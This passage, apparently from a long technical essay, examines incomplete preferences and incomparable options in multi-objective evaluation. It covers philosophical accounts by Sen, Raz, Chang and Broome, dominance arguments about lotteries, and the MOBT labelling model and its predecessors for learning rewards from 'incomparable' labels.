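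Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the difference between two weighted totals changes linearly with w. At w = 0.4 the totals of A, B, C and D are 4.8, 6.4, 5.8 and 4.2, and at w = 0.6 they are 6.2, 6.6, 5.2 and 3.8. Only A and C change places. Together, these two sets of totals fully represent the judge's preferences among the four answers. The totals at w = 0.5 are an example of Aumann's single function. They preserve every ranking the judge makes, but they give A and C the same total, 5.5, as if the two were equally good.

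A choice can be easy even when two of the answers are incomparable. B has the highest total for every weight between 1/4 and 2/3, so a judge with either range can pick B without deciding between A and C. The choice becomes hard only when B is unavailable.

Amartya Sen developed this way of reasoning in 1970 for a different problem, adding up the welfare of different people. Many economists held that nobody can compare one person's gain with another's loss, so they could call a change an improvement only if it was good for some people and bad for nobody. Sen pointed out that people can reject that view without claiming to know an exact exchange rate between one person's welfare and another's. We can judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, because this holds under any remotely plausible weighting of their welfare. Sen called this partial comparability.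 If every weighting is allowed, one option ranks above another only when it dominates it. As fewer weightings are allowed, the ranking covers more pairs, and with a single weighting it is complete.

### A criterion for any number of objectives

With more than two objectives, the possible weights no longer form an interval. A simple alternative is to allow all weights within some distance r of equal weights. Write the weights as 1/d + vᵢ, where the vᵢ sum to zero because all weights must sum to 1. The weighted difference between two options is then

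Σ(1/d + vᵢ)δᵢ = m + Σvᵢδᵢ = m + Σvᵢ(δᵢ − m),

where m is the mean of δ. The last step is allowed because subtracting m from every δᵢ changes the sum by m·Σvᵢ, which is zero.

The numbers δᵢ − m are the conflict component, whose length is √d times the spread. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a vector v of length at most r can change the weighted difference by at most r·√d·spread in either direction, and it reaches this limit when it points along the conflict component. All the weights therefore agree on the ranking exactly when

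|m| ≥ r · √d · spread.

The left side is the average lead under equal weights, and the right side is the most that changing the weights can reduce that lead. A large spread makes a pair incomparable only if the average lead is too small to offset it.

With two objectives, a range of w from 1/2 − h to 1/2 + h corresponds to r = √2·h, and the criterion becomes |m| ≥ 2h · spread. For a conflicting pair, |m| divided by the spread is Shubatt and Yang's value-dissimilarity ratio, so their ratio is the width of the largest range of weights centred on 1/2 over which the pair stays ranked. The ratio is 1/2 for B and C, which stay ranked from w = 1/4 to 3/4, and 1/3 for both A–B and A–D, which stay ranked from 1/3 to 2/3. It is 0 for A and C, which become incomparable if there is any doubt about the weights.

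Suppose one option leads another by 4 points on one objective and 1 point on a second, but trails by 2 points on a third. The mean of δ = (4, 1, −2) is 1, and the conflict component (3, 0, −3) has length √18 ≈ 4.24. The option is better as long as r is at most 1/4.24, or about 0.24. At exactly that distance, the least favourable weights are (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), which make the weighted difference zero.

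The criterion is exact only when r is small enough to keep all the weights non-negative, which means r ≤ 1/√(d(d − 1)). This limit is 0.71 for two objectives, 0.41 for three and 0.22 for five. For larger r, if negative weights are ruled out, every pair that meets the inequality is still ranked, but some pairs that fail it are ranked too. For example, an option that leads by 5 on one of three objectives and ties on the others dominates its rival, but the pair fails the inequality for any r above 0.41.

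The range need not be centred on equal weights. If it has another centre, the weighted difference at that centre replaces m. For example, the range [0.3, 0.6] is centred at 0.45, where A leads D by 1.05. Varying the weights within this range can change the lead by up to 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35, which is enough to reverse it, so A and D are incomparable.

### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is the usual reply to sceptics who say that people who fail to rank two options simply find them equally good. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) illustrates it with Patricia, who must choose between life as an artist and life as a banker. Neither life seems better. If they were equally good, adding $1,000 to the artist's salary would make the artist's life better than the banker's, since anything better than one of two equally good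 options is also better than the other. But the artist's life doesn't seem better than the banker's even with the extra $1,000, so the original two lives were not equally good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity to improvement the "mark of incommensurability", and Ruth Chang also used the argument. The same thing happens with a range of weights. If A gains a short warning that raises its safety from 2 to 3, the threshold for A and C falls from 1/2 to 4/9, which is still inside [0.4, 0.6], so the improved A remains incomparable with C. A's safety would have to rise by at least 1.67 points for A to be better than C at every weight in the range. With a known weight of 1/2, A and C are tied and any improvement breaks the tie.

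The argument depends on the judgement that the improved option is not better than the other. Someone could object that it is better and that Patricia fails to see this. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the original two options are not equally good, and philosophers disagree about what relation they have instead.

### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance

According to Raz, no comparison between A and C holds. It is false that A is better, false that C is better and false that they are equally good. On this view, the range of weights reflects a real gap in the values themselves, which no further information or reflection would fill.

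Chang instead proposes a fourth way of being comparable, which she calls parity. Her best-known argument compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly better than a terrible painter, so the two are comparable. We can imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from the terrible one to Michelangelo. Chang holds that one such small improvement cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, they must be on a par.

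The weight-range model violates Chang's principle. Compare A with a series of answers that all score 4 for helpfulness but have steadily higher safety scores. If w lies in [0.4, 0.6], A is better until the other answer's safety reaches 5.33, and from there until 9.5 the two are incomparable. A tiny increase in safety past 5.33 therefore changes a ranked pair into an unranked one. Someone who accepts the model must either reject the principle or use the word "incomparable" for what Chang would call parity, and the formulas are the same in both cases.

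John Broome suggested in 1997 that the apparent gap may be vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, and "better than" may lack an exact boundary too. It seems odd that A should stop being better at a safety score of exactly 5.33. On this view, each weight in the range is one acceptable way of making "better" precise, and each gives a complete ranking, so it is neither true nor false that A is better than C. Raz holds that it is false.

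The simplest possibility is that the right weight exists and the judge doesn't know it. Suppose the judge thinks every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally likely. The chance that A is better than C is then 50%, and raising A's safety by a tenth of a point increases it only to about 53%, which explains why the improvement seems to settle nothing. But a judge who maximises the expected total should still pick the improved A, because it is ahead by 0.05 points on average. If people see no reason to pick A even after a clear improvement, ignorance of the weight is hard to accept as the whole explanation.

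Ignorance also gives people a reason to think longer. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under fairly broad conditions. They assume that a person's current valuation of an option equals the valuation they expect to have after reflection, and that reflection might reveal versions of the option that differ in value. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and think they can only fight over it or split it. On reflection, they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits both. Reflection changed how they described the options, whereas searching for a better value of w keeps the objectives fixed.

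People can also act without knowing which of these accounts is right. London and Mohseni describe a procedure by Isaac Levi (1990), who considers all weighted combinations of the relevant values. Roughly, an option is admissible if it is best under at least one combination, and further values can decide between the admissible options. Levi attributes uncertainty about values either to a lack of time to reconcile them or to the absence of any unique trade-off. London and Mohseni add the possibility that the trade-off exists but is morally forbidden, as some Kantians would say about putting a price on a person.

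### A dominance argument against incompleteness

Strangely, when a set of utilities ranks the options, a coin flip between two answers can be better than a third answer even though neither of the two is. Suppose w may lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and add a fifth answer E, which scores 6 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. E is incomparable with both A, which is 3 points more helpful and 2 points less safe, and C, which is 2 points less helpful and 3 points safer. But a coin flip between A and C has an expected score of (6.5, 4.5), half a point above E on both objectives, so every utility in the set ranks the flip above E.

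Lederman (2023) objects to this in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, because the person will receive either A or C, never an average of the two. His principle of Negative Dominance allows one lottery to be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. For complete preferences, the principle is hardly controversial. Lederman also notes that average scores don't show which scores occur together. A coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) has the same expected scores as one between (4, 4) and (−2, −2), but only the second can produce an outcome that is positive on both objectives.

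The problem remains even if we give up averages across objectives, because Lederman needs only the weaker assumption that people may use averages when a lottery's outcomes differ on only one objective. One example uses changes in someone's stock of apples and oranges, where (0, 0) means no change.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing two apples is as good as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing two oranges.
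2. By independence, so is a lottery with equal chances of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2).
3. Adding two oranges to (−2, 0) and two apples to (0, −2) improves the lottery, which makes it better than no change.
4. The improved lottery contains (0, 2) and (−2, 2), which average to (−1, 2), and (2, 0) and (2, −2), which average to (2, −1). So a coin flip between (−1, 2) and (2, −1) is better than no change.

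If the person cannot compare either of these trades with making no change, this contradicts Negative Dominance. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and incompleteness, gives up independence, and shows that a consistent theory of this kind exists. Giving up independence is a serious loss, because the representation by a set of utilities depends on it.

Tarsney and colleagues, including Lederman, use the conflict to argue that incomparability does not exist. In their example, two people each face Patricia's choice of careers, and a coin decides the result. In the first lottery, one becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which. In the second, both become artists if the coin lands heads, with slightly higher pay than in the first lottery, and both become bankers if it lands tails. Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but artists earn more in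 the second. The second lottery is therefore better for each person, and so seems better overall.

But if the two careers are incomparable, an outcome with one artist and one banker is incomparable with an outcome with two artists or two bankers, even with a small raise. No outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery is not better. One response is to deny that the careers are incomparable. The same reasoning applies to groups of people as well as individuals, so it also gives a reason to doubt that whole populations can be incomparable.

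Defenders of incompleteness can instead reject the principle that a lottery with better prospects for everyone is better overall. Some egalitarians already do, because the principle ignores how equal people's lives turn out. One can also doubt that a mere chance is good for anyone, since people don't benefit from how their lives might have gone. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that these reasons are unrelated to incompleteness, and they think its defenders would do better to reject Negative Dominance.

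Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue against Negative Dominance with an example about pay and vacation. Someone can choose a job with $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, or a coin flip between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin flip averages $150,000 and 30 days, so a person who values both pay and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the first job. They may prefer it even if they cannot rank it against either of the other two jobs, which Negative Dominance rules out. Francis and Gustafsson criticize the principle as an "overall-ranking fetish" because it makes people care about which outcome ranks higher overall instead of the money and vacation that make outcomes better.

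Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that keeps part of the original intuition. Under it, one lottery may be better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first beats some outcome of the second. The coin flip between A and C passes this test against E because A beats E if w is above 0.4 and C beats E if w is below 0.6, so at least one of them beats E at any weight. The principle suits Broome's account especially well, because that account treats incompleteness as indecision between complete rankings.

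The argument's two principles also contradict each other, even for complete preferences, if the number of possible people is unlimited. Tarsney and colleagues construct two lotteries that give each possible person the same chance of existing. Those who exist have a 2/3 chance of a good life under the first lottery and a 1/3 chance under the second, yet the first is certain to produce more bad lives than good ones, and the second more good lives than bad ones. At least one principle must therefore have exceptions.

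The argument is strongest against people who believe that options are truly incomparable and that we should judge a lottery only by how its outcomes rank overall. It is weaker against people who use a range of weights to judge lotteries, because they already accept that the coin flip between A and C can be better than E, and they can explain why without treating any two of the three answers as comparable.

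### How incomplete is a preference?

Indices such as Kendall's τ measure how much the objectives conflict, whereas Karni and Vierø (2023), in *Comparative incompleteness*, measure how much a person leaves undecided. For a lottery over amounts of money, they find the interval of guaranteed amounts that the person can rank neither above nor below the lottery, and use its length as the measure of "taste incompleteness".

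Suppose the lottery pays $100 or nothing with equal chances, and the person's set consists of two utilities, one linear in money and the other the square root of money. The lottery is worth $50 according to the first and $25 according to the second. Any certain amount between the two is incomparable with the lottery, so the measure is $50 − $25 = $25. Adding utilities between these two would not change the measure, because it depends on the range of the set. For small risks, Karni and Vierø show that the measure is approximately half the variance of the lottery times the gap between the highest and lowest degree of risk aversion in the set.

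A similar measure applies to beliefs. A person who cannot name a single probability for an event may be unable to rank a bet on it against some lotteries with known odds. The odds at which this happens span the same range as the probabilities the person considers possible, and new information can widen that range. In one example, the probability of drawing a blue ball from an urn lies between 1/3 and 2/3. After learning that the urn contains no yellow balls, the person puts it between 1/2 and 1, so the width of the range grows from 1/3 to 1/2.

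Karni and Vierø first compare two people using a strict test, under which one person's preferences are more incomplete than another's if they leave open every comparison that the other's leave open. By this test, a judge of the fever answers whose range is [0.3, 0.6] has more incomplete preferences than one whose range is [0.4, 0.6]. But the test cannot rank [0.3, 0.5] against [0.4, 0.6]. The first judge cannot compare A with D but considers C better than A, while the second cannot compare A with C but considers A better than D.

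The lengths of the intervals can always be compared, but the result depends on the unit used. The fever answers have no price, so one can use safety points instead and ask which answers with a helpfulness of 4 are incomparable with A. For the weight range [0.4, 0.6], these are the answers with a safety between 5.33 and 9.5, an interval of 4.17 points. The range [0.3, 0.5] is equally wide, but its interval runs from 4.14 to 7, which is only 2.86 points. This interval is shorter because safety has more weight, so fewer points of it are needed to settle the comparison.

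Karni and Vierø also designed a payment scheme that gives people a reason to report the interval truthfully. The person names a lower and an upper amount, and the experimenter draws an amount at random. If the draw is below the lower amount, the person gets the lottery, and if it is above the upper amount, the person gets the amount drawn. If it falls in between, the person can choose between the two later but pays a small fee. A person therefore risks paying the fee needlessly by naming too wide an interval, or losing a choice they might have wanted to keep by naming one that is too narrow.

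The scheme assumes that some impulse or piece of news will later settle the choice. People who decide such cases by a fixed rule, such as assuming the worst or keeping what they have, have no reason to pay for a delay, so they would report an interval of length zero even though their underlying preferences are incomplete.

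## How does the spread of utility differences predict an "incomparable" label?

A range of weights sharply separates the pairs a judge can rank from the pairs they can't, but real labels are noisier. The same person may pick B over C one day and click "can't decide" the next, so a program that learns from labels must assign a probability to each answer. The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model (MOBT), which Drago and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in October, uses only the sum and spread of the utility difference vector δ to compute the probability of each of four labels: first better, second better, equally good and incomparable.

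### What should happen at the extremes

Before choosing a formula, Drago and colleagues list what any such model should do in extreme cases. Let x be a positive number that grows without limit.

- If δ = (x, x, …, x), "first better" must become the most probable label.
- If δ = (−x, −x, …, −x), "second better" must.
- If δ shrinks to zero, "equally good" must.
- If every entry of δ is x or −x and both signs occur, "incomparable" must.

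These requirements determine only which label is most probable in the limit. They don't set its probability, and they don't cover unequal differences such as the (3, −1) between B and C.

Drago and colleagues discuss two further properties. Symmetry means that swapping the two options swaps the two preference labels and changes nothing else. Dominance compliance means that when one option dominates the other, a preference for the dominant option must be more probable than the opposite preference and more probable than "incomparable". It need not be more probable than "equally good", because two answers with almost identical scores should count as a tie even if one is slightly better on every objective.

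### The four scores

MOBT gives each label a score:

- first better: ½ Σδᵢ
- second better: −½ Σδᵢ
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ · √d · spread(δ) + β

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total of the four results, so

P(label) = e^(score of that label) / (sum of e^score over all four labels).

The length of the conflict component is √d · spread, and the parameter γ sets how strongly this length pushes the labeller towards "incomparable". The parameter α sets how readily the labeller calls two options equally good, and β sets how readily they answer "incomparable" when the spread is zero. Drago and colleagues require α > 0 ≥ β, which makes "equally good" the most probable label for a pair with no utility differences.

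This example uses α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and treats the scores of the fever answers as utilities. For A and C, δ is (5, −5). Both preference scores are 0, the "equally good" score is 0.5, and the "incomparable" score is 0.5 × √2 × 5 ≈ 3.54. The four exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 34.3, so the probability of "incomparable" is 34.3/37.96, or about 0.90. The last column below shows the probability that the first answer is preferred under an ordinary Bradley–Terry model applied to the total scores.

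| Pair | δ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable | Bradley–Terry on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −4) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| A and C | (5, −5) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A and D | (6, −3) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| B and C | (3, −1) | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| B and D | (4, 1) | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
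| C and D | (1, 2) | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| A and an equal answer | (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Bradley–Terry gives A a 0.50 probability of being preferred, whether A is compared with C or with an equally good answer. MOBT distinguishes the two cases because the spread of utility differences is 5 in the first and 0 in the second. With these parameters, each extra point of spread roughly doubles the odds of an "incomparable" label relative to an "equally good" one.

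Unlike the value-dissimilarity ratio, MOBT's prediction also depends on the size of the utility differences. For a pair with differences of only (0.3, −0.1), the most probable label is "equally good", at 0.34, with "incomparable" at 0.24.

Some of these probabilities look too high. B dominates D, yet the model gives a labeller about a one in six chance of calling them incomparable. A softmax never gives a label zero probability, but the parameters can bring it close. With β = −2 and γ = 0.7, the probability of "incomparable" falls to 0.04 for both B against D and the true tie, but is still 0.84 for A against C. A negative β therefore suits a labeller who seldom uses the label without a good reason, and a larger γ suits one who uses it often when the objectives diverge.

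### One objective brings back the older models

If there is only one objective, δ is a single number and its spread is zero, so the score for "incomparable" is just β. Setting β to minus infinity removes that label, and the other probabilities become

P(first better) = e^(δ/2) / (e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2) + ν) and P(equally good) = ν / (e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2) + ν),

with ν = e^α. This is a model of ties that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. He gave each option a positive strength, which here is e raised to its utility, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths. Two equally strong options tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), which is 0.45 for α = 0.5. Setting α to minus infinity as well removes ties, and dividing through by e^(δ/2) leaves 1/(1 + e^(−δ)), the Bradley–Terry model.

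The factor ½ in the two preference scores makes this reduction exact. With several objectives, it also makes the odds of "first better" against "second better" equal to e^(Σδ), whatever the spread. If a labeller states a preference, MOBT therefore predicts which one by applying Bradley–Terry to the aggregate utility. For B and C, 0.31/(0.31 + 0.04) is the 0.88 in the last column, up to rounding. A developer who discards every tie and every "incomparable" label keeps exactly the data that a single summed reward can explain, and loses the only labels whose frequency relative to the others depends on the spread.

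### Unequal differences can look like conflict

MOBT can treat a one-sided lead as conflict because the spread doesn't measure whether the utility differences have opposite signs. Suppose developers score answers on five objectives, and the first answer leads the second by 4 points on helpfulness and ties on the rest. The first answer dominates, so the label should be "first better". But with γ = 0.9 and the other parameters as before, δ = (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives "first better" a score of 2 and "incomparable" a score of 0.9 × 4 × √(4/5) ≈ 3.22. The probability of "incomparable" is then 0.73, and that of "first better" is only 0.22. Doubling the lead in helpfulness to 8 points raises the probability of "incomparable" to 0.92, even though the first answer is now better by a wider margin.

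A negative β only raises the lead at which the problem appears. At β = −2, the 4-point lead produces a preference again, but a lead of more than about 6.6 points does not, because the spread's contribution grows with the lead while β stays fixed.

A smaller γ would cure this example. Drago and colleagues show that, if dominance is to win whatever the size of the lead, γ must satisfy

γ < √d / (2√(d − 1)).

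The hardest case is the lead of c on a single objective described above. It adds c/2 to the preference score and γc√((d − 1)/d) to the score for "incomparable". Requiring the first amount to be larger gives the limit.

But γ can't be too small either, because of the fourth requirement. There the hardest case is a lone dissenter: d − 1 objectives favour one option by x and the last favours the other by x. The preference score is (d − 2)x/2 and the conflict component has length 2x√((d − 1)/d), so "incomparable" wins in the limit only if

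γ > (d − 2)√d / (4√(d − 1)).

| Objectives | γ must be above | γ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.839 | 0.559 |
| 10 | 2.108 | 0.527 |

With d objectives, the lower limit is always (d − 2)/2 times the upper one. The two limits are equal at four objectives, leaving no value strictly between them, and the lower limit exceeds the upper one from five onwards. MOBT can therefore respect both the fourth requirement and dominance only with two or three objectives. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to their use of the standard deviation. They keep the lower limit as part of the model and treat compliance with dominance as an extra property that is unavailable with four or more objectives.

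### The limits as a ball of weights

The two limits are easier to understand in terms of weights. Leave "equally good" aside and let β = 0. "Incomparable" then has a higher score than either preference when γ√d · spread is larger than |Σδ|/2. Since Σδ is d times the mean m, this is the same as

|m| < (2γ/d) · √d · spread.

This is the criterion for a judge who allows every set of weights within a distance r = 2γ/d of equal weights. MOBT can therefore describe a noisy version of that judge, who tends to answer "incomparable" when the allowed weights give different rankings.

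For two objectives and γ = 0.5, the judge's weight on helpfulness runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. All four conflicting pairs of fever answers change order somewhere in that range, so "incomparable" is the most probable label for each. Lowering γ to 0.14 narrows the range to 0.4–0.6. "Incomparable" is then the most probable label only for the pair A and C, with probability 0.43.

The allowed weights form a ball around equal weights, and the true weights, which can't be negative and must sum to 1, form a simplex (a line segment for two objectives, a triangle for three). The largest ball that fits inside the simplex has radius 1/√(d(d − 1)). Setting the radius of the allowed ball, 2γ/d, equal to this value gives the upper limit on γ. A larger ball includes negative weights. In the example with five objectives and γ = 0.9, the weight on helpfulness can drop to −0.12, so the better answer fails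 to win because the imaginary judge considers the possibility that helpfulness is a fault.

The lower limit reflects the case where one objective disagrees with all the others and every utility difference is the same size. That objective can reverse the ranking only if it has more than half of the total weight, so the fourth requirement is that the ball be large enough for any one objective to have a weight above 1/2.

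A ball is symmetric, so a weight that can rise by some amount above 1/d can also fall by that amount. With five objectives, each weight starts at 0.2 and would need to rise by more than 0.3 but fall by no more than 0.2, which is impossible. With three objectives, each weight must rise by more than 1/6 and can fall by up to 1/3, so both conditions can be met.

Read this way, the fourth requirement is open to doubt. With ten objectives, it requires a labeller to find two answers incomparable when nine objectives favour the first and one favours the second, all by the same large amount. Many people would choose the first. If the requirement covered only fairly even splits, MOBT could satisfy both it and dominance for more than three objectives. With five objectives, requiring "incomparable" only for splits of three to two would lower the minimum γ from 0.84 to 0.23, well below the upper limit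 of 0.56. With ten, the minimum would also be below the upper limit if the requirement covered only splits of six to four or closer.

### A score that uses the signs

Another way out is to replace the spread. Suppose the score for "incomparable" is

κ(Σ|δᵢ| − |Σδᵢ|) + β,

where κ is a positive number that plays the part of γ, and the other three scores stay the same. If the first option leads by G points in total and trails by L, the expression in brackets is twice the smaller of G and L. It is zero whenever one option dominates, however unequal the leads, so dominance compliance holds for every κ and any number of objectives as long as β ≤ 0.

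The fourth requirement also holds if κ is large enough. With a lone dissenter, the bracket equals 2x and the preference score is (d − 2)x/2, so "incomparable" wins in the limit if κ > (d − 2)/4. More even splits need a smaller κ. For five objectives with a lone dissenter, κ must exceed 0.75. At κ = 0.8, the pair with δ = (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a probability of 0.73 for "first better" and 0.10 for "incomparable".

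For two objectives, κ = 0.35 keeps the probability of "incomparable" at 0.90 for A and C. Where one answer dominates, the probability falls from 0.17 to 0.07 for B and D and from 0.18 to 0.14 for C and D. It also falls from 0.46 to 0.30 for B and C, where "first better" becomes the most probable label.

This score also corresponds to a set of weights. If β = 0 and we ignore ties, a preference beats "incomparable" when the better option's lead is more than 1 + 4κ times its shortfall (2.4 times for κ = 0.35). A judge who was sure only that no objective counts more than 1 + 4κ times as much as any other would draw the same border. As κ grows, this set expands to fill the simplex, but unlike the ball, it never contains a negative weight.

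The change leaves the doubtful requirement in place. With ten objectives, κ must exceed 2, so an option must lead by more than nine times as many points as it trails before a preference becomes more likely than an "incomparable" label. If real labellers state preferences at lower ratios, the score will overpredict "incomparable".

The sign-based score doesn't make learning easier either. Drago and colleagues prove that any model that meets their four requirements has a non-convex loss, so the optimiser may stop at a solution that is only locally best. In MOBT, only pairs labelled "incomparable" cause the non-convexity. The sign-based score has kinks where G and L swap as the smaller of the two, and these can make the loss non-convex for every label. It is also unclear whether the labels would let a developer recover the separate objectives. MOBT depends on δ only through its sum and spread,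 which leave out much about the individual entries. The sign-based score depends on the entries more directly, but establishing how much a developer could recover would need a separate proof.

### Three earlier models and a test

MOBT grew out of Bianconi's master's thesis from December 2025, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, which three of the paper's other authors advised. The thesis has stricter requirements than the 2026 paper. The right label must reach a probability of 1 at each extreme, "incomparable" must have probability 0 whenever all objectives differ by the same amount, and no probability may both rise and fall between one extreme and another. A softmax with finite scores cannot meet all these requirements because it gives every label some probability. The 2026 paper weakens them so that they concern only which label is most probable.

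Model A gives the labels nearly the same scores as MOBT does. The preferences get ±Σδᵢ/√d, "equally good" gets a constant K, and "incomparable" gets √d · spread minus a margin. The margin is included because a labeller would probably prefer an option that is far better on some objectives and only very slightly worse on others. With two objectives, the margin means that a disadvantage below a fixed number of points doesn't count, whatever the size of the advantage on the other objective.

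A lacks γ. In MOBT's terms, it fixes γ at √d/2 after the utilities are rescaled. For three objectives this is above the upper limit, so A labels a large lead on a single objective "incomparable". Bianconi presents A as meeting all the requirements once the margin is large, but with seven or more objectives it fails the conflict requirement. For example, if six objectives favour the first option by x and one favours the second by x, "first better" scores 5x/√7 ≈ 1.89x, which is higher than the score for "incomparable", 1.85x minus the margin.

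Model B has a separate score for each pattern of plus and minus signs, calculated by applying those signs to the entries of δ and adding them up. The all-plus pattern gives the score for "first better", the all-minus pattern gives the score for "second better", and the exponentials of the mixed patterns' scores are summed for "incomparable". With two objectives, the mixed scores are δ₁ − δ₂ and δ₂ − δ₁. "Equally good" again gets a constant score, and a margin raises the two preference scores.

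B handles one-sided leads better than A does. For δ = (c, 0, 0, 0, 0) with a large c, the all-plus pattern scores c, but so do fifteen mixed patterns, because the signs given to the zeros don't affect the score. A margin above ln 15 ≈ 2.7 offsets them, however large c is. In general, a margin of ln(2^d − 2) guarantees that dominance beats "incomparable".

Computing B's total for "incomparable" takes only about d steps, even though B has 2^d patterns. The exponentials of all the patterns add up to the product of d factors, e^δᵢ + e^(−δᵢ), and subtracting the exponentials of the two unmixed patterns leaves the total for "incomparable". This weakens Bianconi's case for preferring A, which is that B requires more computation.

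Model C was an attempt to get a convex loss. A softmax loss is convex if every score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of δ. The preference scores already have this form, but the spread does not. Bianconi finds that the best approximation of the spread in this form is a constant, because the spread is the same for δ and −δ, so any slope would only add error. But "equally good" already has a constant score, so the model could no longer distinguish it from "incomparable". Model C therefore drops "equally good" and keeps the other three labels.

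The remaining formula depends only on the sum of δ, so it gives A and C the same probabilities as two identical answers. It also treats the conflict between B and C, which differ by (3, −1), the same as a pair that differs by (1, 1), where one answer dominates. The formula is Davidson's model of ties, with the label "incomparable" in place of the tie. Bianconi mistakenly equates it with Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, in which a judge reports a preference only if the difference in utility passes a threshold.

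Bianconi compared the three models using simulated labellers. The simulation drew 10,000 random points, each with three features between 0 and 1, and formed 5,000 pairs from them. A 2 × 3 weight matrix turned the features into utilities on two objectives, and a simulated expert labelled each pair with the probabilities of A, B or C. Each model then learned a matrix from 4,000 of the pairs, with the margins and constants set to their true values. On the remaining 1,000, Bianconi used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the learned label probabilities were from the expert's. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69.

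| Source of the labels | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.0048 | 0.0082 | 0.0792 |
| Expert B | 0.0072 | 0.0043 | 0.1347 |
| Expert C | 0.0332 | 0.0303 | 0.0032 |

A and B can replace each other with little loss. Learner C imitates expert C well, but its divergence from expert A is 16 times learner A's, and its divergence from expert B is 31 times learner B's. Part of the gap may come from the missing fourth label rather than from C's insensitivity to conflict, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

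The learned matrices show more directly that C cannot tell the two objectives apart. Each row of the matrix represents one objective. C's loss has the same gradient for both rows, so the optimiser changes them identically, and any difference between them comes from their starting values. Only their sum carries information. C's two rows add up to (3.79, 0.74, −1.48), which is almost exactly three quarters of (5, 1, −2), the sum of the true rows if the last true weight is −5. The thesis prints that weight as 5 but probably omits a minus sign, since A and B also learned clearly negative values for it. C thus recovered the aggregate utility up to scale but learned nothing about the individual objectives, and Bianconi left it out of the later experiments.

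The test shows that A and B can recover probabilities that A or B produced, when there are two objectives and three features and several parameters are known in advance. Every expert in the test was a program that followed one of the three formulas, so the result isn't evidence that the spread predicts when people decline to choose.

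## Do people withhold judgement more often when objectives conflict?

Bianconi's simulated experts follow formulas that determine when they call options incomparable. Experiments can test whether conflict has the same effect on people. Some measure how often people put off a choice, others how often they say that two options are incomparable, and others how erratic or unsure their choices become.

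### Putting off a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and left with neither. He would happily have bought either one if it had been the only one in the shop. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) retells the story from a 1993 article by the psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky. The behaviour is odd for someone with a complete ranking, because an encyclopedia that is better than nothing should still be better than nothing when a second one is available.

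In experiments that Tversky and Shafir reported in 1992, people put off a choice more often when they saw two options with a trade-off between them than when they saw a single option or two options of which one dominated the other. The comparison with dominance better isolates the effect of conflict, because both groups had two options to read about. In 1997, Ravi Dhar reported a similar difference between two options and one. A year later, Mary Frances Luce found that people deferred more when the trade-offs were difficult than when they were easy.

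These results have not held up well. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reexamined the published data and ran 40 replications, including both close copies of the original experiments and new tests of the same idea, with 26,703 participants in total. They conclude that the results cast doubt on the earlier findings and that more research is needed to reveal a robust link between conflict and deferral. The claim that a trade-off by itself makes people put off a choice therefore no longer has dependable support.

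The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that people put off decisions they find hard. In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral as two forms*, participants deferred decisions more often when they found them more difficult (odds ratio 2.78). Having similarly attractive options did not predict deferral, but it did predict refusing the options altogether. The study did not vary difficulty systematically, so it can't show that difficulty caused the deferral, and a decision can feel hard for many reasons besides conflict.

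Deferral is a rough proxy for an "incomparable" label, because waiting has its own value for a shopper. Someone who buys neither encyclopedia keeps the money and can come back tomorrow, whereas a labeller who clicks "can't decide" moves on to the next pair without gaining either benefit.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues (2012), in *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences*, came closer to the labelling task by offering some participants an "incomparable" answer. They measured conflict by what they call attribute spread, the size of the advantages that each option has over the other. For two objectives, the spread of δ is half the sum of these advantages, so it increases with attribute spread.

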